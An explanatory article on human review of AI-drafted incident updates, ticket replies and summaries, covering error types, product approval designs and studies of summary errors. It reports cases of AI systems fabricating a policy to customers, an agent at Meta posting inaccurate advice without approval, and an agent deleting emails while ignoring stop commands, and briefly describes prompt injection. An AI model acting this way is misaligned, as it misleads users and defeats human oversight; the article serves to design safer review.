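# Human approval of AI-written content in incident management and service desks

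## What AI writes during incidents and on service desks

Incident management is the work of restoring a service, such as a website or a payment system, after an incident, which is an unplanned disruption or degradation of the service. A response team handles the incident and records it with a severity level, often a number from 1 (critical) to 3 (minor). A service desk handles everyday requests and fault reports from employees or customers. Its agents record each case as a ticket, with fields, internal notes and messages to the requester. ServiceNow, a large maker of service-desk software, also files a single employee's fault as an "incident", although it is an ordinary ticket.

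Incident management and service desk work both involve a lot of writing, and large language models now do part of it. In many tools, the model writes a draft, which is text not yet posted where its intended readers will see it. At an approval step, a reviewer must then accept, edit or reject the draft before it is posted. The reviewer is often the responder or agent handling the case. How much a mistake in the draft matters depends on who reads the text, what they do because of it, and whether anyone can retract it.

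### An incident, from title to post-incident report

The first text written in an incident is usually the title. *Responding to an incident* describes the procedure that Atlassian, a software company, uses itself. Whoever opens the incident record enters a one-line title that answers "What's the emergency?", along with the impact on customers, a severity and the faulty service. For a major incident, the software then pages an on-call incident manager with little more than the record's number, the severity and the title. The page tells the manager where to go and how bad things are. The team can correct the title later, but the page will already have gone out with the original.

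As the team works, it keeps a running summary of what has broken, whom it affects and what people have tried. Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter by the company's reliability engineers, treats keeping this living document as the most important responsibility of the incident commander, the person in charge. In the chapter's example outage, two engineers who join late catch up by reading the document, and the commander updates it before colleagues in another office take over for the night. The sample in O'Reilly's *Appendix C. Example Incident State Document* makes the communications lead responsible for the summary, with a detailed status update due at least every four hours. The team can correct an error in the summary at any time, but a newcomer may already have spent an hour following a wrong lead.

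Status updates inform people outside the response. Atlassian writes one version for staff, with the current status, the next steps and the time of the next update. It writes a shorter one for customers, who mostly want to know whether the service is working again and, if not, when it will be. FireHydrant's *AI-Drafted Status Page Updates* describes a drafting tool built around the same two audiences. *Post a message on the status page*, guidance for the British government's website GOV.UK, names government publishers as the main readers and gives model sentences for four stages: investigating, identified, monitoring and resolved. A message at the "identified" stage gives the cause in simple terms and an estimated time to fix, so publishers can decide whether to wait or make other plans.

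A published update is hard to remove. In *deleting an update*, Adams (2021) asked on Atlassian's user forum how to delete one from Statuspage, the company's widely used status-page product. An Atlassian employee answered that the product couldn't do this, and customers were still adding their names to the request in November 2025. The team can post a correction, but the wrong update stays on the page.

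The post-incident report, also called a postmortem or post-incident review, follows the repair. Engineers and managers use it to decide what to change, and some companies publish it. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) gave the network company's customers a minute-by-minute timeline, an explanation of the fault and a list of follow-up work. A company can amend such a report, but if it names the wrong cause, engineers may harden the wrong component, and nobody may re-examine the cause once the report is out.

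### A ticket, from work note to knowledge article

Texts written for tickets are shorter and have fewer readers. When an employee reports that a laptop no longer connects to the office network, for example, the agent who picks up the ticket writes internal work notes about what they tried and what a colleague in the network team suggested. Other agents rely on these notes if they take over the ticket, but the requester should never see them. According to USC's *comments and work notes*, a university's instructions for ServiceNow users, customers can see comments but not work notes, and only a checkbox on the same form determines which of the two an agent is writing.

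Employees act at once on the reply to their request, by changing a setting, ordering a new laptop or giving up. The reply is also the hardest text to withdraw. Zendesk, another maker of service-desk software, tells its customers that they cannot unsend an email or delete a comment. They can make a public comment internal or redact sensitive data, but this changes only the ticket, not the email already in the requester's inbox. JetBrains' *Revise Public Comments* describes a 60-second grace period before the company's helpdesk product sends the notification email.

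Once a fault is fixed, the agent writes a resolution note explaining how. Other agents consult the note when a similar fault comes in. The requester, who has to decide whether the problem is really solved, may read it too. Under the rules in ServiceNow's *Reopening an incident*, the notice that a ticket is resolved contains a link for reopening it, but nobody can reopen a ticket once it is closed. A customer in the forum thread *Resolved vs Closed Email Notifications* described a set-up in which requesters first see the note in the closing email, 72 hours after the resolution. By then, a requester who finds the note wrong can no longer reopen the ticket.

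Finally, an agent may turn the solved case into a knowledge article with instructions for colleagues and often customers. The service desk can edit or unpublish the article at any time, but someone has to notice a mistake first, and people who follow the article months later have usually never seen the original ticket.

### What the model works from

A model that drafts any of these texts works from a source record, which consists of the chat messages, alerts, notes and fields that the software passes to it. The reviewer can check the draft against the same record. The record's contents vary by product. Rootly, an incident-management company, lists metadata, alerts, timeline events and action items, plus Slack messages and meeting transcripts where the customer permits them. ServiceNow's ticket summaries cover what agents enter in five fields: short description, description, work notes, additional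 comments and email. Neither product's record includes phone calls that nobody wrote up.

An AI summary can be no better than the record it is based on, and vendors acknowledge this. Xurrent warns that its *AI Incident Summarizer* produces a limited summary when an incident has few notes, and that a summary does not update after it is generated. Rootly advises customers who notice a missing detail to add it to the record and generate the text again. This is sound advice when people have time to follow it. But in Google's illustrative example of a badly run outage, the engineer who knows most is too busy with the repair to tell anyone what is going on. A record kept by people that busy will be thin when others most want a summary.

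A full record can also be wrong. Prince recounts that during the Cloudflare outage, the team at first suspected a very large denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a network with traffic. The symptoms came and went, which is unusual for an internal fault, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on outside infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. People in the internal incident chat worried about a recent series of attacks. A change to database permissions had actually triggered the outage by doubling the size of a configuration file, which then exceeded the routing software's limit. An early AI summary of the chat could have represented every message accurately and still led readers to suspect an attack. A reviewer would not have caught the error by comparing the summary with the chat.

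According to Zendesk's *About auto assist*, the software draws on a ticket's public comments and internal notes when it suggests a reply, including earlier AI-written comments that an agent approved. If no written procedure or help article fits, it uses similar solved tickets. A wrong answer that one agent approved may therefore become source material for later suggestions.

### Fabrication, distortion and omission

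Apart from mistakes in the source record itself, errors in an AI draft are failures to match that record. A fabrication is a statement that nothing in the record supports. Goldman (2025) reported a clear example in *A customer support AI went rogue*. Users of the programming tool Cursor were logged out when they switched devices, and an AI system that signed its emails "Sam" told them that this was expected under a new login policy, which did not exist. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions before a co-founder of the company apologised.

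A distortion misreports something in the record, such as a time, a person, a cause or a degree of certainty. The research paper *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) makes the same distinction between fabrication and distortion, using different terms. It calls a passage an "extrinsic hallucination" if the model ignored the source, and an "intrinsic hallucination" if the passage misrepresents terms from the source. In practice, the same sentence can be either. If a draft says "we have emailed customers", that is a distortion when a responder wrote "we should email customers" and a fabrication when nobody mentioned an email.

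An omission is something the reader needs that is in the record but missing from the draft. The 2020 paper's definitions don't cover omissions, because they apply only to words in the summary. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (Nirujan, Patil and colleagues, 2026) does cover them. It labels parts of AI-written summaries of software bug reports as supported, incomplete or fabricated, with no separate label for distortions. Bug reports are similar enough to tickets that the same labels work for both. Every summary leaves things out, so what counts as an omission depends on the reader. For example, leaving out the name of the failed server is an omission in a summary for an engineer but not in one for a customer.

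In this invented example, some card payments fail at a payment company. A model drafts an update for staff and customers that is short and clear but almost entirely wrong: "All card payments failed because of a database failover. We have emailed customers." (A failover is a switch from a main system to its backup.)

| In the source record | In the draft | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of European card payments failed | All card payments failed | Distortion of the scale |
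| One engineer guessed at a database failover; nobody confirmed it | A database failover was the cause | Distortion of the certainty |
| Nothing about an email to customers | The company has emailed customers | Fabrication |
| Refunds are still pending | Nothing about refunds | Omission |

Each error misleads different people. Shops outside Europe may stop taking cards for no reason. An engineer who joins late may start with the database. Atlassian tells its incident managers to write "the root cause is currently unknown" when they don't know it, rather than leave the cause out. The support team will not email customers because it believes an email has already gone out, and customers who are owed money will not learn about it. The claim about the email might be true, because a colleague could have written to customers without noting it in the chat. The reviewer cannot check this from the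 record and has to ask.

### Four ways of posting

How AI-written text reaches its readers determines whether a person can question it first. Some tools write a draft on request, when a responder or service desk agent presses a button or types a command. That person then edits the draft and posts it. PagerDuty, which makes software for on-call teams, offers this for status updates to staff and, according to PagerDuty's *AI‑Powered Incident Communications from Slack in Early Access* (2026), for public status pages in an early-access programme. Other tools make unprompted suggestions. Zendesk's software places a proposed reply where the agent would otherwise type, and some incident tools offer responders a ready-made update when activity in the channel suggests that one is due. In both arrangements, a person can edit the text and must approve it before it goes out.

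When AI-written content is posted automatically with an option to undo, people review it after it is published. For example, Datadog's *Incident AI* posts meeting summaries to the incident's timeline and chat channel during a call, and users can then approve, edit or reject them. Rejecting a summary removes it from the timeline for everyone and hides it in the chat, but people may already have read it and acted on it.

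Automatic posting without review has no such check. When someone marks an incident as resolved, Datadog's software posts a final summary to everyone in the channel. In the payment case, that summary could omit the refunds, just as the team is about to disperse. The emails from "Sam" are also in this category, as are templates with AI-written parts. Datadog's *Incident Variables Reference* lists placeholders that insert a generated description of the issue, its impact or the remedy into notifications, including automated ones. FireHydrant's *AI Summary Variable, Raised Custom Field Limits, User Notification Filters, and more!* announced a placeholder that can pass the latest summary on to emails, other channels and internal status pages. Someone then has to correct a single error in each of those places.

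Datadog's software automatically shows each responder who joins an incident channel a summary that only they can see, and Atlassian's *Summarize incident in Slack* describes the same feature. An error in a private summary spreads less far, but the only person who can catch it is the newcomer, who needed the summary because they did not yet know what had happened.

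## How a draft is approved and posted

After something triggers a draft, the software gathers the source record, the model writes the text and the tool displays it to a reviewer. Once the reviewer has accepted or edited the draft, the software posts it, often with a label and a log entry, and somebody may have to correct it later. Errors can enter at any of these stages, including after the reviewer's decision.

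### From trigger to draft

In Rootly, the responder decides when to generate a draft. The dialog for changing an incident's status has a "Generate with AI" button next to the message field, and the Slack commands for marking an incident as mitigated or resolved open the same dialog. Responders who click the button were about to write a message anyway, so they are already thinking about the subject when the draft appears.

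Software from incident.io, another incident-management company, starts many of the drafts itself. According to the help page *Suggestions*, it prompts responders with ready-made updates and proposes a new incident summary each time someone shares an update. When the team resolves the incident, the software searches the channel for follow-up work that people discussed and proposes any that seems to be missing from the tasks already on file. Suggested summaries and follow-ups are on by default, so responders may see them even if no one on the team chose to use them.

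A trigger that fires too early gives the model little information to use. In *Incident summaries with AI* (2023), incident.io told customers that a suggestion would appear only when there was enough information for a good summary and the existing one was becoming out of date. ServiceNow's *Summarize a security incident with Now Assist for Security Incident Response* sets a cruder threshold of 50 words in the input fields. Colleagues' requests for updates would count toward that total even if they contained no details of the incident. Rootly promises that its AI will report when it has too little context instead of guessing, but this is harder to guarantee than a word count.

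The software then takes a snapshot of the source record, which may lack things the reviewer has read. If the customer's settings keep Rootly's software out of a private incident's Slack channel, a responder who has been following that channel may not realise that the model had no access to it. Datadog summarises calls using a transcriber that joins the meeting as a participant. Joining may take 10 to 30 seconds, and if the meeting has a waiting room, someone has to let the transcriber in. It misses anything people say before it joins.

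Snapshots also go out of date. Suppose the payment company from the earlier example generates an update at 14:05, when 4% of European card payments are failing. At 14:15 an engineer reports failures in North America too, and at 14:20 the communications lead approves the 14:05 draft. The draft matched the record when the model wrote it, so a reviewer who checks it only against the messages it came from won't notice that it leaves out North America. Many tools let the user regenerate the text, but the reviewer has to suspect a problem first. It would help if the tool showed the time of the last message included in the draft, or warned the reviewer when newer ones had come in.

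The way a model is asked for a draft affects the errors it makes. Leadley's *Lessons learned from building our first AI product* (2024) describes how incident.io built its suggested summaries. The developers had the model return four separate parts: the problem, its impact, its causes and the steps people had taken so far. Only the problem was compulsory. A model that must always give a cause will write one even when nobody knows it. The model also sometimes made up next steps for resolving the incident, which a tired responder might carry out. Fixing this took a day of rewording the instructions, though it might have taken half an hour.

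Leadley and colleagues tested their changes by replaying the company's past incidents up to a chosen time and hiding everything later. They included incidents that had just started, with hardly any data, and long ones with thousands of messages. Such tests show how a summary would have looked in the middle of an incident, when people most need it.

### What the reviewer sees

ServiceNow shows the summary before anyone approves it. When an analyst selects "Summarize" on a security incident, the text appears in a banner at the top of the record or on an overview tab. Selecting "Share to work notes" opens a window where the analyst can edit the text, and ServiceNow instructs them to verify it there before saving. On the same page, ServiceNow warns that summaries "might miss key details". It describes a similar process for ordinary tickets. The approval step therefore protects the work notes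 but not the analyst, who has already read the summary and may be acting on it. The window may also cover the notes that the analyst should compare with the text.

In ServiceNow's agentic workflows, a model works through several steps, for instance to write resolution notes. The company's *In-product experience for agentic workflows* describes a side panel that lists each run and its state. A run that has produced some output is marked "Ready for review", while a run without output is marked "Completed". The "Ready for review" state alone does not show whether the software is holding any output until the user approves it, and the workflow may already have changed fields on the ticket.

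Review depends on the "Supervised by" field, which names the person responsible for answering the workflow's questions. Other people can read the questions, but only the supervisor can answer them and let the workflow continue. This makes it clear whose job the review is, but a workflow can get stuck when its supervisor's shift ends. Users get an alert when a run needs input, and an icon next to the finished output opens a list of its sources, such as help articles and other records.

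Approving a draft can trigger actions the reviewer doesn't see. In an example from ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action*, an automated process has an AI agent write the resolution details of an incident, then pauses while a support user reviews them in the panel. Once the user approves the text, the process can use it in email notifications. The user needs to know about the emails, because wording that is fine for a colleague may be wrong for a customer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for software developers, recommends showing the reviewer of a sensitive cybersecurity action exactly what the agent proposes to do, with only the context needed to judge it. For a draft, this would mean showing the final text, its recipients and the channel.

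The designs differ most in what happens when nobody responds:

| Design | What starts the draft | Where the reviewer sees it | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| incident.io, suggested summary | Someone shares an update | In a chat thread or the dashboard | The old summary stays |
| Rootly, status message | A responder clicks a button | In the status dialog | The message stays unsent |
| ServiceNow, ticket summary | A user clicks "Summarize" | In a banner or tab, then an editable window | The summary stays out of the work notes |
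| ServiceNow, supervised workflow | A user or an event | In a side panel, after an alert | The workflow waits for its supervisor |
| Datadog, meeting summary | A call linked to the incident | In the timeline and chat, already posted | The summary stays up |

### Accept, edit, reject or ignore

The developers at incident.io argued about this default before launching suggested summaries in November 2023. The software could propose a new summary for a person to accept or reject, or it could update the summary automatically and let people undo the change. Some engineers strongly favoured automatic updates because they thought a fresh summary with a few possible mistakes would be better than a stale one. Teams usually wrote a summary when they declared an incident and changed it only when they resolved it, so newcomers were reading old information.

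The company chose to have the AI suggest updates rather than make them automatically. In its experience with other products, people who get one unhelpful result from an AI feature tend to ignore it from then on or turn it off, and it saw some of this among its own early users. Leadley, who led the project, also didn't want responders to have to fix bad updates. Each suggestion came with buttons for accepting it, editing it or marking it as bad, and the company would reconsider automatic updates if the clicks gave it enough confidence.

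In January 2024, users clicked one of the buttons on 20% of suggestions and ignored the other 80%. Of the suggestions they acted on, they accepted 63%, edited 26% and rejected 11%, so they accepted about 13% of all suggestions. Leadley concluded that the company did not yet have a good enough case for updating summaries automatically.

It is unclear why responders ignored these suggestions. Many may never have seen them, because they appeared inside a chat thread, and Leadley considered making them more visible. Others may have read a suggestion and judged it useless, or meant to come back to it. Under the automatic design, all of these suggestions would have replaced the existing summary unless someone undid the change, so every newcomer would have been shown text that nobody might have read.

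The 63% is an acceptance rate, so it doesn't measure how many of the summaries were correct. People also accept wrong drafts, for reasons covered in the section on automation bias. An edit doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer found an error, since they may only have changed the tone. People made no edits to about 71% of the suggestions they used. Although people ignored 80% of the suggestions, AI was writing half of all summary updates by then, probably because people had previously written so few during incidents.

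These figures describe the feature's first months, and incident.io does not appear to have published newer ones. Both the models and the product have changed since. According to the company's *Changelog*, suggestions became available in the dashboard in August 2024 and in Microsoft Teams in March 2026. In December 2024 the company also announced automatic names and summaries for incidents that start from an alert. These incidents have no earlier human summary to overwrite, which removes one objection to automatic text, but the name may be the only information the person on call has.

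OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, another guide for developers, describes software that lets an application attach a message to a rejection and passes that message back to the model. For example, a reviewer could write that nobody has confirmed the database failover, and the model could write a new draft that leaves it out. The reviewer then has to check the second draft, which may also differ in places they had already found correct.

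### Pausing a run and resuming it

The approval step is harder to build when an agent writes the draft. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task and calls tools, such as a function that sends an email. The developer has to make the program pause partway through, perhaps for hours, and then resume with the reviewer's answer.

OpenAI's software for building agents can hold back a tool call until a person decides whether to approve it. The developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or under a condition written in code. When the model calls a tool, the software checks this rule first. If the call needs approval and nobody has decided yet, the software records a request instead of executing the call and pauses the run at the end of that turn. The application shows the request to a person, stores the decision and resumes the same run from its saved state. It can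 keep that state in a database while it waits, so no server has to stay running.

The request contains the details of the call, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. If the application displays all of them and nothing changes them afterwards, the reviewer approves the same text that is sent.

The developer sets the condition that decides which drafts a reviewer sees. In a toy example from OpenAI's code samples, an email needs approval only if its subject line contains the word "spam". A real rule can have the same weakness. If a company requires approval only for emails containing the word "refund", the reviewer won't see an email that promises customers their money back without using that word. A person can also approve a tool for the rest of the run, and the software keeps this decision even if the run pauses and resumes. Someone who approves the first email this way will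 not see the second one before it goes out.

LangGraph, a framework for building agents made by the company LangChain, lets developers place a pause anywhere inside a node, which is one step of a program. At the pause, the framework saves the program's state under an identifier and waits indefinitely for an answer. When the answer arrives, the framework restarts the node from its beginning, so any code in the node before the pause runs again.

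If a node posts "We are investigating" and then pauses for approval of a longer update, it will post the first message again when it resumes. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate node, or to design them so that repeating them has no further effect.

The restart can also change the text after approval. Suppose a developer puts the drafting and the pause in the same node. When the reviewer approves the draft, the node starts again and the model writes a second, slightly different draft. The program then posts the second draft, which nobody has read. The developer can prevent this by drafting in an earlier node and posting the saved copy. A simpler program can have the same problem if the reviewer approves a template and the software fills in the AI-written parts only when sending it.

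A draft is more likely to be out of date after a long pause, so LangChain advises rechecking outside information such as prices, stock or policies before acting on the approval. An incident tool could check whether the severity or status has changed since the draft was written, and send the draft back for review if it has. For approvals handled in an outside system, LangChain also recommends submitting a changed request as a new job rather than rewriting the original. The same rule would suit drafts, because a colleague who edits an approved update before it is posted may introduce an error.

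Developers may also change the software while a run is waiting for approval, so the run may resume on a different version from the one that paused it. OpenAI recommends that companies with long approval times store a version number with each paused run and keep the old version of its software installed alongside the new one.

A team also has to decide what happens when no reviewer answers. For sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises blocking the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable. That default makes sense for a command that deletes data, but blocking a status update means customers hear nothing while their payments fail. The team could have the tool call a second reviewer after ten minutes, or post a short message that a person wrote in advance.

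### Asking first and being able to post

An approval step doesn't help if the agent can post by another route. In March 2026, The Information reported that an in-house AI agent at Meta had caused a major security alert. An engineer had used the agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) adds that only the engineer should have seen the reply.

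An employee followed the advice, which was inaccurate. For almost two hours, Meta employees could access company and user data that they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that nobody had mishandled user data.

The agent was able to post on the forum, whatever its instructions were. With read-only access, it could still have given the engineer the same wrong answer, but a person would have had to decide to publish it. That person might have tested the advice first or pasted it in unread. An approval step only gives someone a chance to catch an error before it is posted, and in this case nobody had that chance.

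An instruction to ask first is a weaker safeguard than it seems, as a Meta safety researcher had found a month earlier. Summer Yue asked an agent from the open-source project OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue explains that this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room for more. The agent lost her instruction in the process and started deleting emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent continued despite repeated commands to stop.

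An instruction is part of the text the model reads, and the model may misread it or the software may drop it. An attacker can also hide instructions in a ticket or web page to trick the agent into ignoring the original ones, which is known as prompt injection. Permissions are set in software outside the model, so an agent whose account has no right to post still cannot post if an instruction is lost or ignored.

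Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's tool for investigating and repairing faults in cloud services, has a run mode that determines whether it asks before acting and permissions that determine which resources it can reach. In Review mode, the agent might propose restarting an application and show an administrator buttons for approving or denying the restart. According to Microsoft's documentation, these buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails and post to Teams without them, guided by its own reasoning and the team's instructions. A team that wants its incident messages to wait for approval has to set a separate policy, which can allow a tool, block it or have the agent ask first.

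Other companies offer similar settings. GitLab lets administrators set each tool to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny" (*Agent tool governance*). ServiceNow has a supervised mode for an agent's tools, in which a person must approve an action before it happens (*Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*). Atlassian lets administrators of its service-desk product choose between a supervised and an autonomous agent (*Execution modes in Request Resolver*). Settings for individual tools are more work to maintain, but with them a team can let an agent write internal notes freely and still hold its emails to customers for approval.

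GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for agents that work on software projects. Its designers assumed that an agent would try to do things it shouldn't. The agent can read the project but cannot write to it directly. To add a comment, it puts a request in a buffer. After the agent finishes, a separate stage checks whether the project's owners allow that type of change and whether the agent stayed within its limit, for example three proposed code changes per run. This stage also removes passwords and other secrets, and can strip unwanted content such as web links. Only requests that pass every check go ahead.

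These checks follow fixed rules, so a polite, well-formed comment that names the wrong component as the cause would pass them all. The separation gives a team a place to add a human reviewer, between the buffer and the posting, and GitHub mentions approval gates as one use of the separation. The reviewer should come after the automatic clean-up, because if the software removes a link from an approved update, customers may read "follow the instructions here" without the link to the instructions.

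### Labels, logs and corrections

Defending Meta, Clayton told The Verge that a disclaimer in the post's footer and the employee's own reply showed that the employee knew they were dealing with an automated bot. Clayton also said that the agent had only answered a question, and that the harm would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had known better or done other checks.

Further checks probably would have prevented the harm, and people should test technical advice before they apply it, whoever wrote it. But using this as a defence moves responsibility from the engineer who ran the agent to anyone who read the forum. Readers can't tell from a label saying a machine wrote the text whether a person has checked it, or which sentence is wrong. Some may treat the text with suspicion, while others assume that a colleague looked at it before it appeared.

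ServiceNow places a label beneath any field that an agentic workflow has changed, so a human agent who takes over the ticket can see which values to be careful with. A more informative label would distinguish "written by AI, not reviewed" from "written by AI, approved by the communications lead at 14:20". The information for such a label often exists already. For example, Datadog records who approves or edits one of its meeting summaries.

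To find out later how an error got through, a team needs the original draft, the text as posted and the record that the model worked from. Tools keep different parts of this. The incident.io software that Leadley describes stores the model's response, and ServiceNow keeps a workflow's processing steps, the supervisor's answers and the final output. GitHub logs the agent's network traffic, its exchanges with the model and its use of tools. For Datadog's meeting summaries, an outside company records and transcribes the call, then deletes its data after seven days. An engineer who writes the post-incident report two weeks later will have the summary but can no longer check it against that recording. A log of clicks also doesn't show whether the reviewer compared the text with anything.

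In Datadog's timeline, nobody can approve a meeting summary after someone has edited it, because the edited version takes precedence. The software therefore treats the editor's wording as final, although a hurried edit can introduce a new mistake. Rejecting a summary is irreversible, so users must confirm it first. Rejection also removes everything that was right in the summary, so a user who finds one wrong sentence in a long summary may do better to edit it.

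An error can return after a correction if the team fixes it in only one place. Approved text at incident.io feeds later drafts, as it does with Zendesk's suggested replies, because the software reads the previous summary along with the latest update and the conversation in the channel. If a responder accepts a summary that blames a database failover, and a colleague later writes in the channel that the database was fine, the summary still blames the failover and the model has two conflicting statements to work from. It is safer to correct the summary as well, before anyone shares the next update and triggers a new draft.

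## Which errors AI summaries contain

Nirujan and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.2 summarise each of 80 bug reports from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, under three headings: the steps that reproduce the fault, what happens, and what should happen instead. They instructed the model not to invent anything and to write "Not specified" where the report gave no information. Three of the researchers independently labelled the parts of each summary and judged 47.9% of the parts incomplete and 12.3% fabricated, so the original reports fully supported only about 40%.

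The omission figure partly reflects a length limit. The researchers capped some summaries at 180 tokens and others at 90 (roughly 70 words), and few people could summarize a long bug report in that space. Status updates also have to be short, so the limit isn't unrealistic. But it doesn't explain why the model made something up in about one part in eight, despite an explicit instruction not to.

Error rates also differed between the three headings. To explain this, Nirujan and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each piece of text as it processes the rest. The reproduction steps received the least attention and the expected behaviour the most, so the researchers concluded that the steps are the most prone to error. This is weak evidence because they measured attention in five older models, none of which had written the summaries, and they acknowledge that attention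 doesn't always reflect how a model reasons.

A simpler reason to be careful with steps is that their order matters. If clearing a cache and then restarting a service fixes a fault, a resolution note that reverses the two may not work, even though it contains all the right words. Nirujan and colleagues planted errors, including reordered steps, in thousands of other summaries to train error-detecting software. The software detected 89% of the reorderings and 95% of the additions, but only 38% of the removals.

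### Errors in summarised conversations

To summarise an incident channel, a model has to turn first-person messages from many people into a single third-person account. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) catalogues errors in this kind of conversion. The researchers had Llama 3.3 summarise 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long, and experienced annotators checked every summary for ten kinds of error. About 70% of the summaries contained at least one fabrication or distortion, and 30% left out at least one whole turn. By the strictest standard, 73% left out some detail, but Ramnath and colleagues call that standard unrealistic.

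Some of these errors are specific to conversations. Suppose that at the payment company, Priya writes at 14:02 that a database failover might be the cause. At 14:06 Tom writes that he has switched traffic back to the main database. At 14:09 Priya reports that 4% of European payments are still failing, and at 14:12 Tom adds that refunds are stuck. An AI summary could misreport this exchange in several ways:

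| Error | In the summary | What may happen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | Tom suspected a failover | A newcomer asks Tom for evidence he doesn't have |
| Wrong order | 4% of payments were failing, so Tom switched databases | The switch looks like a fix that may have worked |
| Missed turn | Nothing about refunds | Nobody tells the customers who are owed money |
| Claim presented as fact | Traffic is back on the main database | Nobody checks whether the switch took effect |

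Ramnath and colleagues found a wrong speaker or a wrong order in 24% of summaries. They found the last error in the table, which they call "viewpoint distortion", in 21%. They consider it acceptable in casual conversations but not when, for example, a bank's agent is talking to a client. Incident summaries need the stricter standard, because an engineer may announce a change before finding out that it didn't work.

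Claims presented as facts tended to come at the start of a summary, and swapped speakers and reordered events in the middle. Invented content came mostly at the end, where the model often added a comment of its own. A closing sentence such as "The team continues to monitor the situation" is worth checking against the channel. Most of the turns missing from the summaries came from the middle of the conversation, which in an incident may be where the team ruled out the first suspected cause.

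These conversations had only two speakers, labelled "Human" and "Assistant". An incident channel may have a dozen people replying to each other in threads, so a model has more chances to credit the wrong person. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the rates for incident channels are unknown.

Incident drafts also give the times of many events, and a model's accuracy with these times can depend on how the source presents them. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) used models to extract facts from 460 public reports. The three most advanced models they tested gave the correct start time for about 95% to 100% of the reports from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, but for only 47% to 65% of Google Cloud's. Microsoft's reports were slightly longer on average, so length doesn't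 explain the gap. Even if a tool is reliable with one kind of record, a team should test it again before using it with another.

### Omissions against fabrications

Medical researchers have counted omissions and fabrications in more detail. For *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), Williams, Bains and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits. Two emergency physicians in training compared each summary with the original note. They found no errors in a third of the summaries, but 42% contained fabrications, 47% left out clinically relevant information and 10% contained distortions.

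The older GPT-3.5 fabricated something in 64% of its summaries and distorted something in 36%, clearly worse than GPT-4 on both counts. Omission rates were similar, at 50% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for GPT-4. One possible reason is that a model can get better at sticking to the note without getting better at selecting what the next doctor needs.

The fabrication rate is probably higher than it would be in normal use, because identifying details had been removed from the notes and 15 of GPT-4's 48 fabrications filled one of these gaps with a guess. Many of the others were things that discharge summaries usually contain, such as a follow-up appointment nobody had arranged or advice on when to come back. The equivalent in an incident summary would be a promise to publish a full report within five days, as many companies do, when the company involved had made no such promise.

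Most of the errors were minor. A senior physician rated their potential for harm at an average of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. Three errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could have caused permanent harm, and two of those were omissions. Two of the distortions presented an interim plan as the final one. The same error could easily happen in an incident where the plan changes every half hour.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference between omissions and fabrications. Ten physicians commented on 147 summaries produced by a tool built into the patient records system at the University of California, San Diego. The researchers counted 46 remarks about missing information and only five about fabricated or wrong information. One of the five concerned a patient whose heart-valve disease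 was "severe" in the notes and "moderate" in the summary. The researchers concluded that omissions may be the larger threat.

These numbers reflect what physicians chose to mention, so they don't measure how many errors there were. A physician who knows the patient may notice a missing transplant assessment at once, but has to reread the notes to discover that a plausible detail is false. The tool used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 that could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, including its own output. The researchers counted 27 remarks about such technical limits, including a complaint that a summary covered only two notes. Current models can process far more text, so omissions of this kind should now be rarer.

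Kahl and colleagues also cite Asgari and colleagues (2025), who found a fabrication rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45% in 450 clinical notes. These figures are hard to compare with those of Williams and colleagues, because the rate depends on what researchers count. One false sentence in a summary of twenty sentences gives an error rate of 5% if they count sentences and 100% if they count summaries. Omissions were more common than fabrications in all three medical studies, but the difference ranged from slight to ninefold.

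Clinical notes are a fair comparison for incident records in some respects. Busy professionals write both, with abbreviations and guesses that they later revise, and the next reader may act on a summary without opening the original. But a doctor's note is already an organised account by someone trained to write one, while an incident channel changes by the minute and contains half-finished thoughts from people who may disagree. It is also easier to say what counts as an omission in medicine, because doctors have a better idea of what a discharge summary should include than a response team has of what belongs in an update.

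### Summaries of real incidents

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tested AI summaries of 50 security incidents at Google. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarized each closed ticket from everything in it except the final summary an analyst had written at the time. Fifteen security analysts then read tickets and compared the two summaries without being told which one the AI had written. In 211 comparisons, they preferred the human summary 61% of the time. They mentioned missing details in the AI summary in 35% of comparisons and factual errors in 42%.

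Many of the factual errors slightly changed something in the ticket. The model gave an incident's codename as the name of the malware. In another case, an analyst had recommended to a support engineer that a user change their credentials, but in the summary, the engineer told the user to do so (the wrong-speaker error in the table above). Other statements had no basis, such as the claim that a project's owner was working to improve security.

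The omissions could be just as serious. One summary of a leaked key left out that the analysts had found no evidence that anyone had used it, which is probably the first thing a manager would want to know. Analysts mentioned missing details in 62% of comparisons for malware incidents but only 24% for phishing. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for two or three sentences without technical words, and a malware incident is hard to describe that way.

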